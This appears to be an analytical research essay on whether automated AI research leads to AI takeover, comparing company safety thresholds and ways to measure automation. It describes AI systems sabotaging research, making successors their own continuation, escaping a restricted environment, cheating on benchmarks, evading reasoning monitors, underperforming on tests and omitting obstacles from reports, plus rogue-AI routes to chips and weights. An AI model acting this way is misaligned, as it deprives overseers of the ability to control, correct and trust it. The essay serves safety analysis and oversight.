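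The AI does not have to solve alignment completely, because it may get a successor whether or not it helps build one. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an AI that refuses to help will probably be succeeded by a model whose goals it had no part in choosing. Suppose it values a future with no successor at 1, a successor it shaped itself at 0.3, and one that people built without its influence at 0.05. Refusing is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 26% chance of stopping everyone from building a stronger model, which seems unlikely while several companies are racing one another.

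Salib's answer is that AIs might cooperate with one another better than people do, perhaps by showing each other their code, and could slow human researchers down by corrupting their data, adding bugs and producing false leads. An AI acting on its interests in this way would be sabotaging the same research that proponents of the master-capability claim expect it to speed up. It would also need to do this at every leading company, so Salib's plateau requires AIs to be very good at deception and coordination before any takeover.

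**Copying.** An AI could also make copies of itself, which would have exactly the same goals. Salib objects that copies become rivals if each one cares about its own achievements, and that large groups often act in ways no member intended. Copying doesn't make any single AI smarter, and the supply of chips limits the number of copies. Still, thousands of copies with the same goals and expert skill in hacking or research may be enough for some takeover scenarios.

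Whether a model sees its copy as a rival may depend on how its developer trained it to think of itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues that stated what "I" meant for the model. In one version it meant the model's weights, and in others its current running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each version used 1,200 dialogues, which also covered what would end that self but expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then asked the models to choose between options in invented situations.

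Untrained models treated an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers, compared with 70% for models that identified with their weights, 80% for those that identified with their goal and 83% for those that identified with their preferences. These three groups also accepted being replaced by a copy more often, in 74% to 95% of answers, compared with 47% for the untrained models. An AI that identifies with its weights, goal or preferences can therefore avoid much of the rivalry Salib describes by copying itself.

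Hao and Ho also tested a scenario in which the model had built a far more capable successor and would retire once people put the successor to use. The untrained models chose to have the successor follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose this less than half the time, and made the successor their own continuation in 43% to 48% of answers. Training on plain statements about identity, none of which expressed a wish to survive or gain power, was enough to produce the sort of choice Agent-4 makes in *AI 2027*.

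The scenario doesn't test Salib's prediction, because the successor already existed and the models had no option to refuse to build one. It was also a multiple-choice question, and the models had no tools or access to real training. Choosing an answer doesn't show that a model could or would carry it out.

An AI may not care what its successor wants. Many possible goals are short-term, such as getting a high score on the current task. If that task is to build a better model, an AI with this goal will build one even if the new model would pursue something else entirely. Salib's argument doesn't apply to such an AI, because the AI loses nothing if its successor has different goals. But the AI also has no reason to plan a takeover, so any danger has to come from the successor or from what happens along the way.

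Companies decide what their models work on, and they can retrain a model that refuses. An AI might therefore help build a successor it fears, much as some employees of AI companies work on systems they think are dangerous. In this case the company chooses the successor's intended goals, so the third step fails from the first AI's point of view. But people are safe only if the company can make the successor adopt those goals.

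Salib's argument therefore applies best to an AI that has lasting goals, understands the risk, cannot yet align a successor, and can refrain from building one. It is a reason to expect a takeover by such an AI to be less likely or to come later. It gives little reassurance about an indifferent or obedient AI, and most AI research now seems to depend on AIs closer to these.

### When no AI plans a takeover

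In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test, Redwood Research argued that, as things stand, models with the same kind of flaw as those agents will start recursive self-improvement. It meant score-seeking, not a secret wish for power. A score-seeking model tries to do well by whatever measure will judge its current task, regardless of what its developers intended.

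Redwood Research's earlier essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts score-seekers with schemers, which hide their real aims while working toward a long-term goal. Score-seekers are safer in several ways. They want things that people can easily give them, one copy has little reason to protect another, and they often misbehave openly because they don't care about being caught later. But the essay describes four ways they could still cause humans to lose control.

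The earliest danger is that score-seeking AIs would produce work that looks better than it is, which Redwood calls Potemkin work. This could happen especially in safety research, because it is harder to measure than capabilities research. Suppose automated researchers made capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research only twice as fast. After one year, the company would have ten years of capabilities progress and two years of safety progress, but it might believe it had ten years of both.

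The three other dangers come later:

- **Instability.** One copy might take up an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and spread it to others through shared notes or memory.
- **Manipulation.** Score-seekers are cheap to satisfy, so another AI or a hostile group could win their help by promising them high scores.
- **Enforcement.** A sufficiently capable score-seeker might decide that taking control is the most reliable way to make sure of its score.

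In Conitzer's view, avoiding all this by fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction, because building the AI that takes over the research would itself be the last alignment work that people did. If that AI is flawed, nobody is left to correct it. He still thinks some automated alignment work would be better than none if companies go ahead anyway.

Earlier evidence fits Redwood's first mechanism fairly well. When agents trained small models for a benchmark, some trained them on the test questions, and the best agent cheated most often. A model can do this without a plan, as long as it is trying to raise a score and has a shortcut available. We don't know how much this kind of cheating would corrupt safety research at a leading company. Redwood also notes that sloppy work could slow capabilities research, which would help if people used the extra time well.

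One reader, replying to the Redwood Research post, accepts that a model can do serious harm without a hidden plan but objects to the jump from this incident to takeover. The test involved two models, one of them unreleased, and OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals and switched off some safeguards. The public evidence does not show which model did what, whether either had a goal that lasted beyond the test, or whether either wanted power. Even the claim that they were seeking a high score is an interpretation of their behavior. The reader says the path from there to an intelligence explosion and a takeover is a coherent threat model, but that the incident does not establish it.

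This is a fair objection to the later links in the chain. It is weaker against the first link, that flawed models will do the research, because the reader also cites a case from ordinary AI research. OpenAI told a model to speed up the training of a small language model and to post the results only on an internal channel. Without being asked to hack anything, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results publicly. This case makes it likely that companies will automate research with models that sometimes break rules to finish a task, but it doesn't show whether those models' successors would seize power.

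A decomposition based on the abilities of a schemer would partly miss this route. An evaluator using it would look for an AI that can deceive, plan for months, recognize tests and copy itself to other servers. A score-seeking researcher could be mediocre at all of these and still help to produce a dangerous successor, so a company could test it, find nothing alarming and go ahead. The decomposition becomes useful again at the end, because whatever finally takes control must be able to hack, persuade or obtain weapons. Until then, the main question is how well people can check research they did not do, which depends on the company as much as on the AI.

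### A company's chips or its own

The steps also depend on who runs the research. A company might automate research on its own chips and surprise everyone with the result, or a rogue AI might escape with a copy of itself and have to find chips before it can improve. Clymer and colleagues, who discuss both cases, worry that if companies automate research internally, governments may recognize a dangerous ability too late to respond. An escaped AI could acquire resources, keep improving and become extremely dangerous only months or years later.

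The table shows what the AI doing the research needs in each case before a more capable successor exists.

| Subtask | A company runs the research | A rogue AI finds its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Needed | Needed, with far fewer chips |
| Hacking | Dropped | Needed to steal its own weights, and perhaps chips |
| Copying itself to new servers | Dropped | Needed |
| Getting money and chips | Dropped, because the company pays | Needed |
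| Deception | Dropped, unless the AI is scheming | Needed to stay hidden |
| Long-range planning | Mostly dropped, because people plan the project | Needed |
| Persuasion | Dropped | Useful for renting servers and recruiting helpers |
| Getting people to approve its work | Needed | Dropped |
| Aligning a successor to itself | Dropped, unless the AI is scheming | Needed, unless it is indifferent |
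| Political strategy and weapons | Left to the successor | Left to the successor |

The company-run case best fits the master-capability claim, since research skill and a willing company are nearly all the AI needs to produce its successor. It also gives people the most chances to intervene, because they own the chips, choose when to begin a training run, and can test the successor before anyone uses it. These chances are less useful if the tests fail, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently could not distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

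A rogue AI would be free of the company's control, but it would need most of the skills that the master-capability claim treats as unnecessary. Its compute bottleneck would also be much worse. If it had a hundredth of the company's chips, both for running copies of itself and for experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that its research output would be a hundredth of the company's. A month of the company's progress would take it more than eight years. Pistillo's group cites a similar estimate by leading researchers that an AI company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of its computing power, would probably make less progress than it does today.

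A rogue AI could do better than this by stealing each new model as companies develop it, or by using algorithms that companies publish. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold at which AI could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year "with little compute", but they count anything up to 100 times the amount that leading developers use for training as little. An escaped AI would have great trouble collecting that much unnoticed. It would probably have to get rich, recruit helpers or hack on a large scale first, which would already require several of the other skills on the original list.

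An AI could also avoid having to find chips elsewhere by staying inside the company and secretly running its own research there, as in the rogue deployments that METR studied. It would not need to earn money or move its weights across the internet, and it would have better chips than it could steal. It would still need to deceive its monitors, and a secret project large enough to train a leading model would take chips that the company expected to use for something else. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that, before agents automate most of their research, companies build tools to detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power.

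## Which capabilities should be tracked?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already include AI research among the abilities they test their models for. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. To write a threshold for AI research, each company had to decide how it would recognize automated research and how it would respond.

### Where three companies draw the line

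The table compares the levels in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Earlier level | Main level | What the main level calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers for at most five times their cost, or automated research has doubled the rate of AI progress | Company plans for security, monitoring and outside review |
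| OpenAI | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Exceptional security against theft, and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

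Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on July 8, and Google published version 3.1 of its own on April 17. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promised to revise it, but in November the company was still rating new models by the same levels.

Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. It currently tests only for AI research, which suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess. Anthropic argues that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats on its list "develop very quickly". This is close to the weak version of the master-capability claim, because Anthropic treats AI research as a route to the other dangers but keeps separate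 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

The doubling test compares current progress with the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen also counts.

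Twice the rate of progress means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Double the rate would therefore be a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9) in a single year. If computing still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which used to take three years.

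Anthropic warns that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of AI progress. If research labor and chips matter equally, as in Cotra's estimate, doubling productivity makes software progress about 1.4 times as fast. If software also supplies half of all progress, AI as a whole improves only about 1.2 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace would take about nine times the labor. Anthropic made the distinction between productivity and progress explicit in April, after readers pointed out that the old wording was unclear, according to its change notes (Anthropic, 2026).

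METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold pace put Anthropic almost exactly at this threshold by October, though the true pace could be on either side of it. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and the answer also depends on what caused the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips explain more than half of it, the case that automated research was the cause would be much weaker.

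In March 2025, Anthropic set a capability level for automating entry-level AI research, which served as an earlier warning, and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered weak evidence. Two weeks later, a rewritten policy took effect. The current version has no lower level, although Anthropic says that adding earlier or more easily measured levels may be sensible.

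The consequences of crossing the line have changed too. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

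Google puts AI research and misalignment in the same part of its framework because it thinks AI that speeds up AI research could reduce society's ability to manage every other AI risk. The framework also has a level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Redwood Research describes a danger in which flawed AIs do the research, and tracking research ability together with misalignment suits that danger better than testing research skill alone.

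Google also recommends stronger protection against theft for models that advance AI research than for other dangerous models. On a five-level scale from the research organization RAND, it recommends a little more than level 2 for models that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation, level 3 for models that have sped up AI research, and level 4 for models that can automate it. A thief with enough chips could use a model that automates AI research to reach abilities far beyond those in the other categories. The level for models that have only sped up research is lower because Google expects those gains to come from building the models into a company's way of working, which a thief would not get by copying the weights.

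### Thresholds that register late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post, argues that OpenAI's Critical level would be triggered only after years' worth of progress. If the "several months" in OpenAI's definition means six, and the pace rises to exactly five times the 2024 rate, the post estimates roughly three years of progress before OpenAI has to stop, though six months at that pace works out to two and a half. At Anthropic's twofold rate, six months would contain one year of progress. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, gives no useful earlier warning, because by then AI already does research better than the best people.

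Another complaint in the post is that nobody could check the test. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to its model o3. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6. If that was a full generation, OpenAI was already moving about 2.5 times as fast as in 2024, and if it was only half of one, about 1.25 times as fast. Release dates are a poor measure of how long the work took, but OpenAI does not define a better one.

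AI self-improvement also gets less outside testing. By the post's count, it was the only one of OpenAI's tracked categories for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no external evaluator. Government institutes and private companies had tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but only for the High level in self-improvement. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

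The post instead proposes that OpenAI stop when METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, passes two months. A good researcher takes roughly that long to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. An independent body would decide whether a model had passed the threshold. In May, when the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, the post estimated that this left seven doublings, or about two years, to prepare. But the estimate assumes that automated research doesn't speed up the trend. If the horizon doubled every two months, seven doublings would take 14 months.

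OpenAI's High level partly addresses this, since it is meant to prompt investment in safety and security well before a model reaches the Critical level. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November. But a High rating in self-improvement requires only stronger security controls, whereas a High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misaligned models before OpenAI uses them widely inside the company.

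Companies can also act before they confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. By mid-August, while it was still checking whether Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had added monitoring, paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and the safeguards that the company thought it required, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The formal requirement to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so it can be short. The early slowdown may have mattered more, but it followed a break-in at another company and a warning about hacking, and a rise in research speed does not produce that kind of incident.

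Thresholds that trigger late are a problem even when the current risk is low. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gave little credit to safeguards or alignment training, and METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A safety argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, and automated research would speed up that improvement.

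According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI, and Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

### What else companies could measure

Using a threshold requires good evidence of whether it has been crossed. Most public evidence comes from benchmarks, which measure what AI can do in a test but not how much of its own research a company has handed over to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, GovAI's March 2026 paper, proposes fourteen measures that cover both. It also discusses what it calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets.

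The table gives all fourteen. For the last nine, the columns on timing and error are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | What it detects | How early | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Before automation | Tasks have clear goals, leak into training data and soon become too easy |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Before automation | Results depend on who takes part and which tasks they get |
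| Planted sabotage | Whether monitors catch an AI told to cheat | Before or during | The AI acts on instructions, in an artificial setting |
| Misalignment tests | Whether a model tends to misbehave | Before or during | Models recognize tests and behave better |
| Computing needed for a fixed score | The pace of progress | After the research succeeds | More chips for experiments look like better researchers |
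| Staff surveys | How much AI seems to help, and which teams | During | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI use in major decisions | Handover of judgment | During | People may not notice how far AI shaped a choice |
| Researchers' time | What is left for people to do | During | Hours spent on review may be careless hours |
| Defects in AI's work | Whether review keeps up | After the errors | It counts only the defects that somebody finds |
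| Attempts to subvert research | How much checking is needed | After the attempts | A fall may mean that AI hides better |
| Number of researchers | Replacement of people | Late | Companies may hire more people if each one achieves more |
| How chips are used | A shift toward running AI researchers | During | The same chips may serve several purposes |
| Computing's share of research spending | Machines replacing labor | Late | Bigger training runs raise it too |
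| Lists of what AI may do unapproved | Trust that a company has granted | Before or during | Practice may be looser than the list |

The earliest measures of AI research ability are the least like real research. A benchmark can show years ahead that AI is getting closer to doing research, but the paper cautions that it may not show how far away that is. Real research has unclear goals and takes longer than benchmark tasks. The most direct measures, such as what people still spend their time on, become informative only once a company has begun to hand research over to AI.

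Pairs of measures can be more useful than single ones. If AI plays a growing part in major decisions while defects in its work become more common, the company is probably trusting it too soon. Comparing safety teams with other teams would show whether safety research is falling behind. Companies could make these comparisons cheaply with existing tests and surveys.

OpenAI has begun to publish figures of this kind. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labor (Fortune, 2026). This ratio is a poor measure of speed, because agents may spend much of that time on work nobody would have paid a person to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a more useful breakdown, in which OpenAI sorted agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing directions to reporting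 results. Between January and August, agents did more in the later phases, but they still rarely did high-level planning.

The phase to watch is when agents move from running experiments to choosing them. At that point, the company has handed over the work that AI has been worst at, and people lose the part of the process that lets them steer the rest. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher, one that sets its own questions, by March 2028. The share of projects that began with an agent's idea would show how near that is, although the share could be misleadingly high if agents propose many bad ideas and people approve them out of habit.

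The same report also shows how hard it is to measure AI's contribution. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, as more people used OpenAI's coding agent and more chips became available. Either change could explain the rise.

Outsiders can estimate only a few of these measures. GovAI's researchers suggest starting with the number of researchers and chip use, which have public sources. They think governments could collect others, including major decisions involving AI and AI's attempts to subvert research, in confidence and possibly as industry-wide totals. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for common measurements and incident reports. Without common measurements, each company tracks its progress on its own index, so Anthropic's doubling and Google's steady line may not describe the same thing.

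### If automated research supplies skills quickly

If the conversion lags are short, testing for each skill separately gives almost no warning. Persuasion scores, for example, would stay low until AI research was automated and then rise within a few months. People would do better to track research ability and the pace of progress, and to act before research is automated.

How long before depends on the safeguards. Suppose a safeguard takes time s to build, research becomes automated at date R, and a skill follows after a lag c. The safeguard is ready in time only if work on it starts by

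R + c − s

If the safeguard takes longer to build than the skill takes to arrive after R, work on it has to start before R. In the earlier invented example, research was automated in month 18, every lag was 3 months, and a takeover became feasible in month 21. Work on a safeguard that took 9 months to build would have to start by month 12, six months before anyone could observe automated research.

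In that example, OpenAI's Critical level would be reached far too late. If a fivefold speed-up began in month 18 and had to last for six months, the level would be reached in month 24, three months after the takeover became feasible. Anthropic's doubling would probably occur before month 18, because the pace of progress can double while people still do an important share of the work. But even a doubling in month 12 would leave no time to spare.

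If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2027, as several of the AI Futures Project's methods suggest, and other dangerous capabilities follow soon after, work should already have begun on any safeguard that takes a year to build. Strong security against theft may well take that long, because it involves buildings, staff and suppliers as well as software.

Forecasts of R have moved by years in a few months, so a company that prepares for the earliest plausible date will often prepare too soon. Companies therefore have reason to begin with safeguards that are useful anyway, such as better monitoring of agents, and to hold back the most demanding ones until several measures agree. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. That is a substantial amount, but a company can switch the monitoring off if the alarm turns out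 to be false.

### If the other skills are slow

If the other required skills arrive long after automated research, automated research is a much weaker sign of when a takeover becomes feasible. Reed thinks the focus on automated research is misplaced because he expects most skills to be delayed until there is practice data from the wider economy. Someone who agrees should track whichever required skill is furthest behind, and the data that could speed up its development.

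In the example, lags of 24 months mean that persuasion and planning arrive on their own, in months 30 and 36. If a company obtained good records of long projects and their outcomes, and these cut the lag for planning to 6 months, planning would arrive in month 24. Persuasion would then be the last skill to arrive, and the scenario would move from month 36 to month 30. The same improvement in persuasion data alone would leave the scenario at month 36, because planning would still arrive then. Someone tracking only the pace of AI research would miss this difference.

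The data worth tracking records the outcomes of actions. Companies could disclose when they acquire such data about persuasion, politics or long-term planning, and whether they train models on it. For physical production, the equivalent measure would be the number of factories and laboratories where AI directs the equipment and receives the results.

Current policies are weakest on these skills. Of the three companies, only Google has a threshold for manipulation, and it calls that threshold exploratory. OpenAI fully tracks a category only if it passes five tests, one of which is that the company can measure the ability. The rule is sensible for a policy that has to trigger specific safeguards. But skills that are hard to measure are also hard to train, so the rule tends to leave out the skills with the longest lags, which determine when takeover becomes possible if those lags are long.

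OpenAI also studies some abilities without fully tracking them. These include long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources. In 2025, OpenAI split up an older category that covered both of these and self-improvement. Of the resulting categories, it chose to fully track only self-improvement. A company that expected long lags might instead have fully tracked the others and only studied self-improvement.

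### If other skills come first

Hacking should stay on the list even if automated AI research would later supply it, because it reached dangerous levels first. Testing must also continue after a model passes a threshold. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general goal. The rating alone doesn't show which of the two a model can do. The tests also need replacing because, according to GovAI's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the limit of what Anthropic's hacking tests could measure.

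Hacking should also be tracked regardless of when models become good at it. OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". A model makes every other measurement less reliable if it hacks its test environment, deliberately does badly on tests, hides its reasoning or misreports its work. These abilities belong on the list however long the conversion lags turn out to be, since people rely on the measurements in every case.

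This problem appears to be growing. Mowshowitz notes from OpenAI's system card that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. These omissions matter especially in a research assistant, because a company that measures automation by its agents' reports might believe they had finished work they had only partly done.

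In the original example, persuasion and planning arrive 6 months after automated research, and physical production arrives 24 months after it. The next table shows what four narrow approaches would miss in that example.

| What people track | First alarm | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether AI research is automated | Month 18 | Hacking, 12 months earlier |
| Only a fivefold pace that lasts six months | Month 24 | Any chance to act before a takeover that needs no factories |
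| Only planning | Month 24 | The cause of the jump, which was visible in month 18 |
| Only hacking | Month 6 | Any sign of when the other skills will come |

Different cases can hold for different skills, so a company that applied one case to all of them would be wrong about at least one. In 2026, AI was already dangerous at hacking. Agents could also train small models within hours in skills that have exact tests, so the lags for those skills may be short. Nobody knows the lags for persuasion and political strategy, and the lag for physical production is almost certainly long.

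None of GovAI's fourteen measures directly estimates a conversion lag, but a company could. Every few months, it could give its best agents a fixed amount of computing power to train a model in a skill the company had neglected, then record how far they got and how many rounds of real feedback they needed. If agents got further or needed fewer rounds in successive tests, that would be a warning that the lags were getting shorter, even if the company's released models had not improved at that skill.

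The experiment has drawbacks. For persuasion or deception, it would create a model with the ability that people worry about, so the company would need to keep the model small and secure and delete it afterward. Testing it on people would raise ethical problems, while testing it on simulated people might only show how well it manipulates other AIs. Agents that know the purpose of the experiment could also deliberately underperform. Companies could still begin with harmless stand-ins, such as creative writing or selling a product to volunteers who know they are talking to an AI, to see whether models are starting to learn skills that lack exact scores as quickly as skills that have them.
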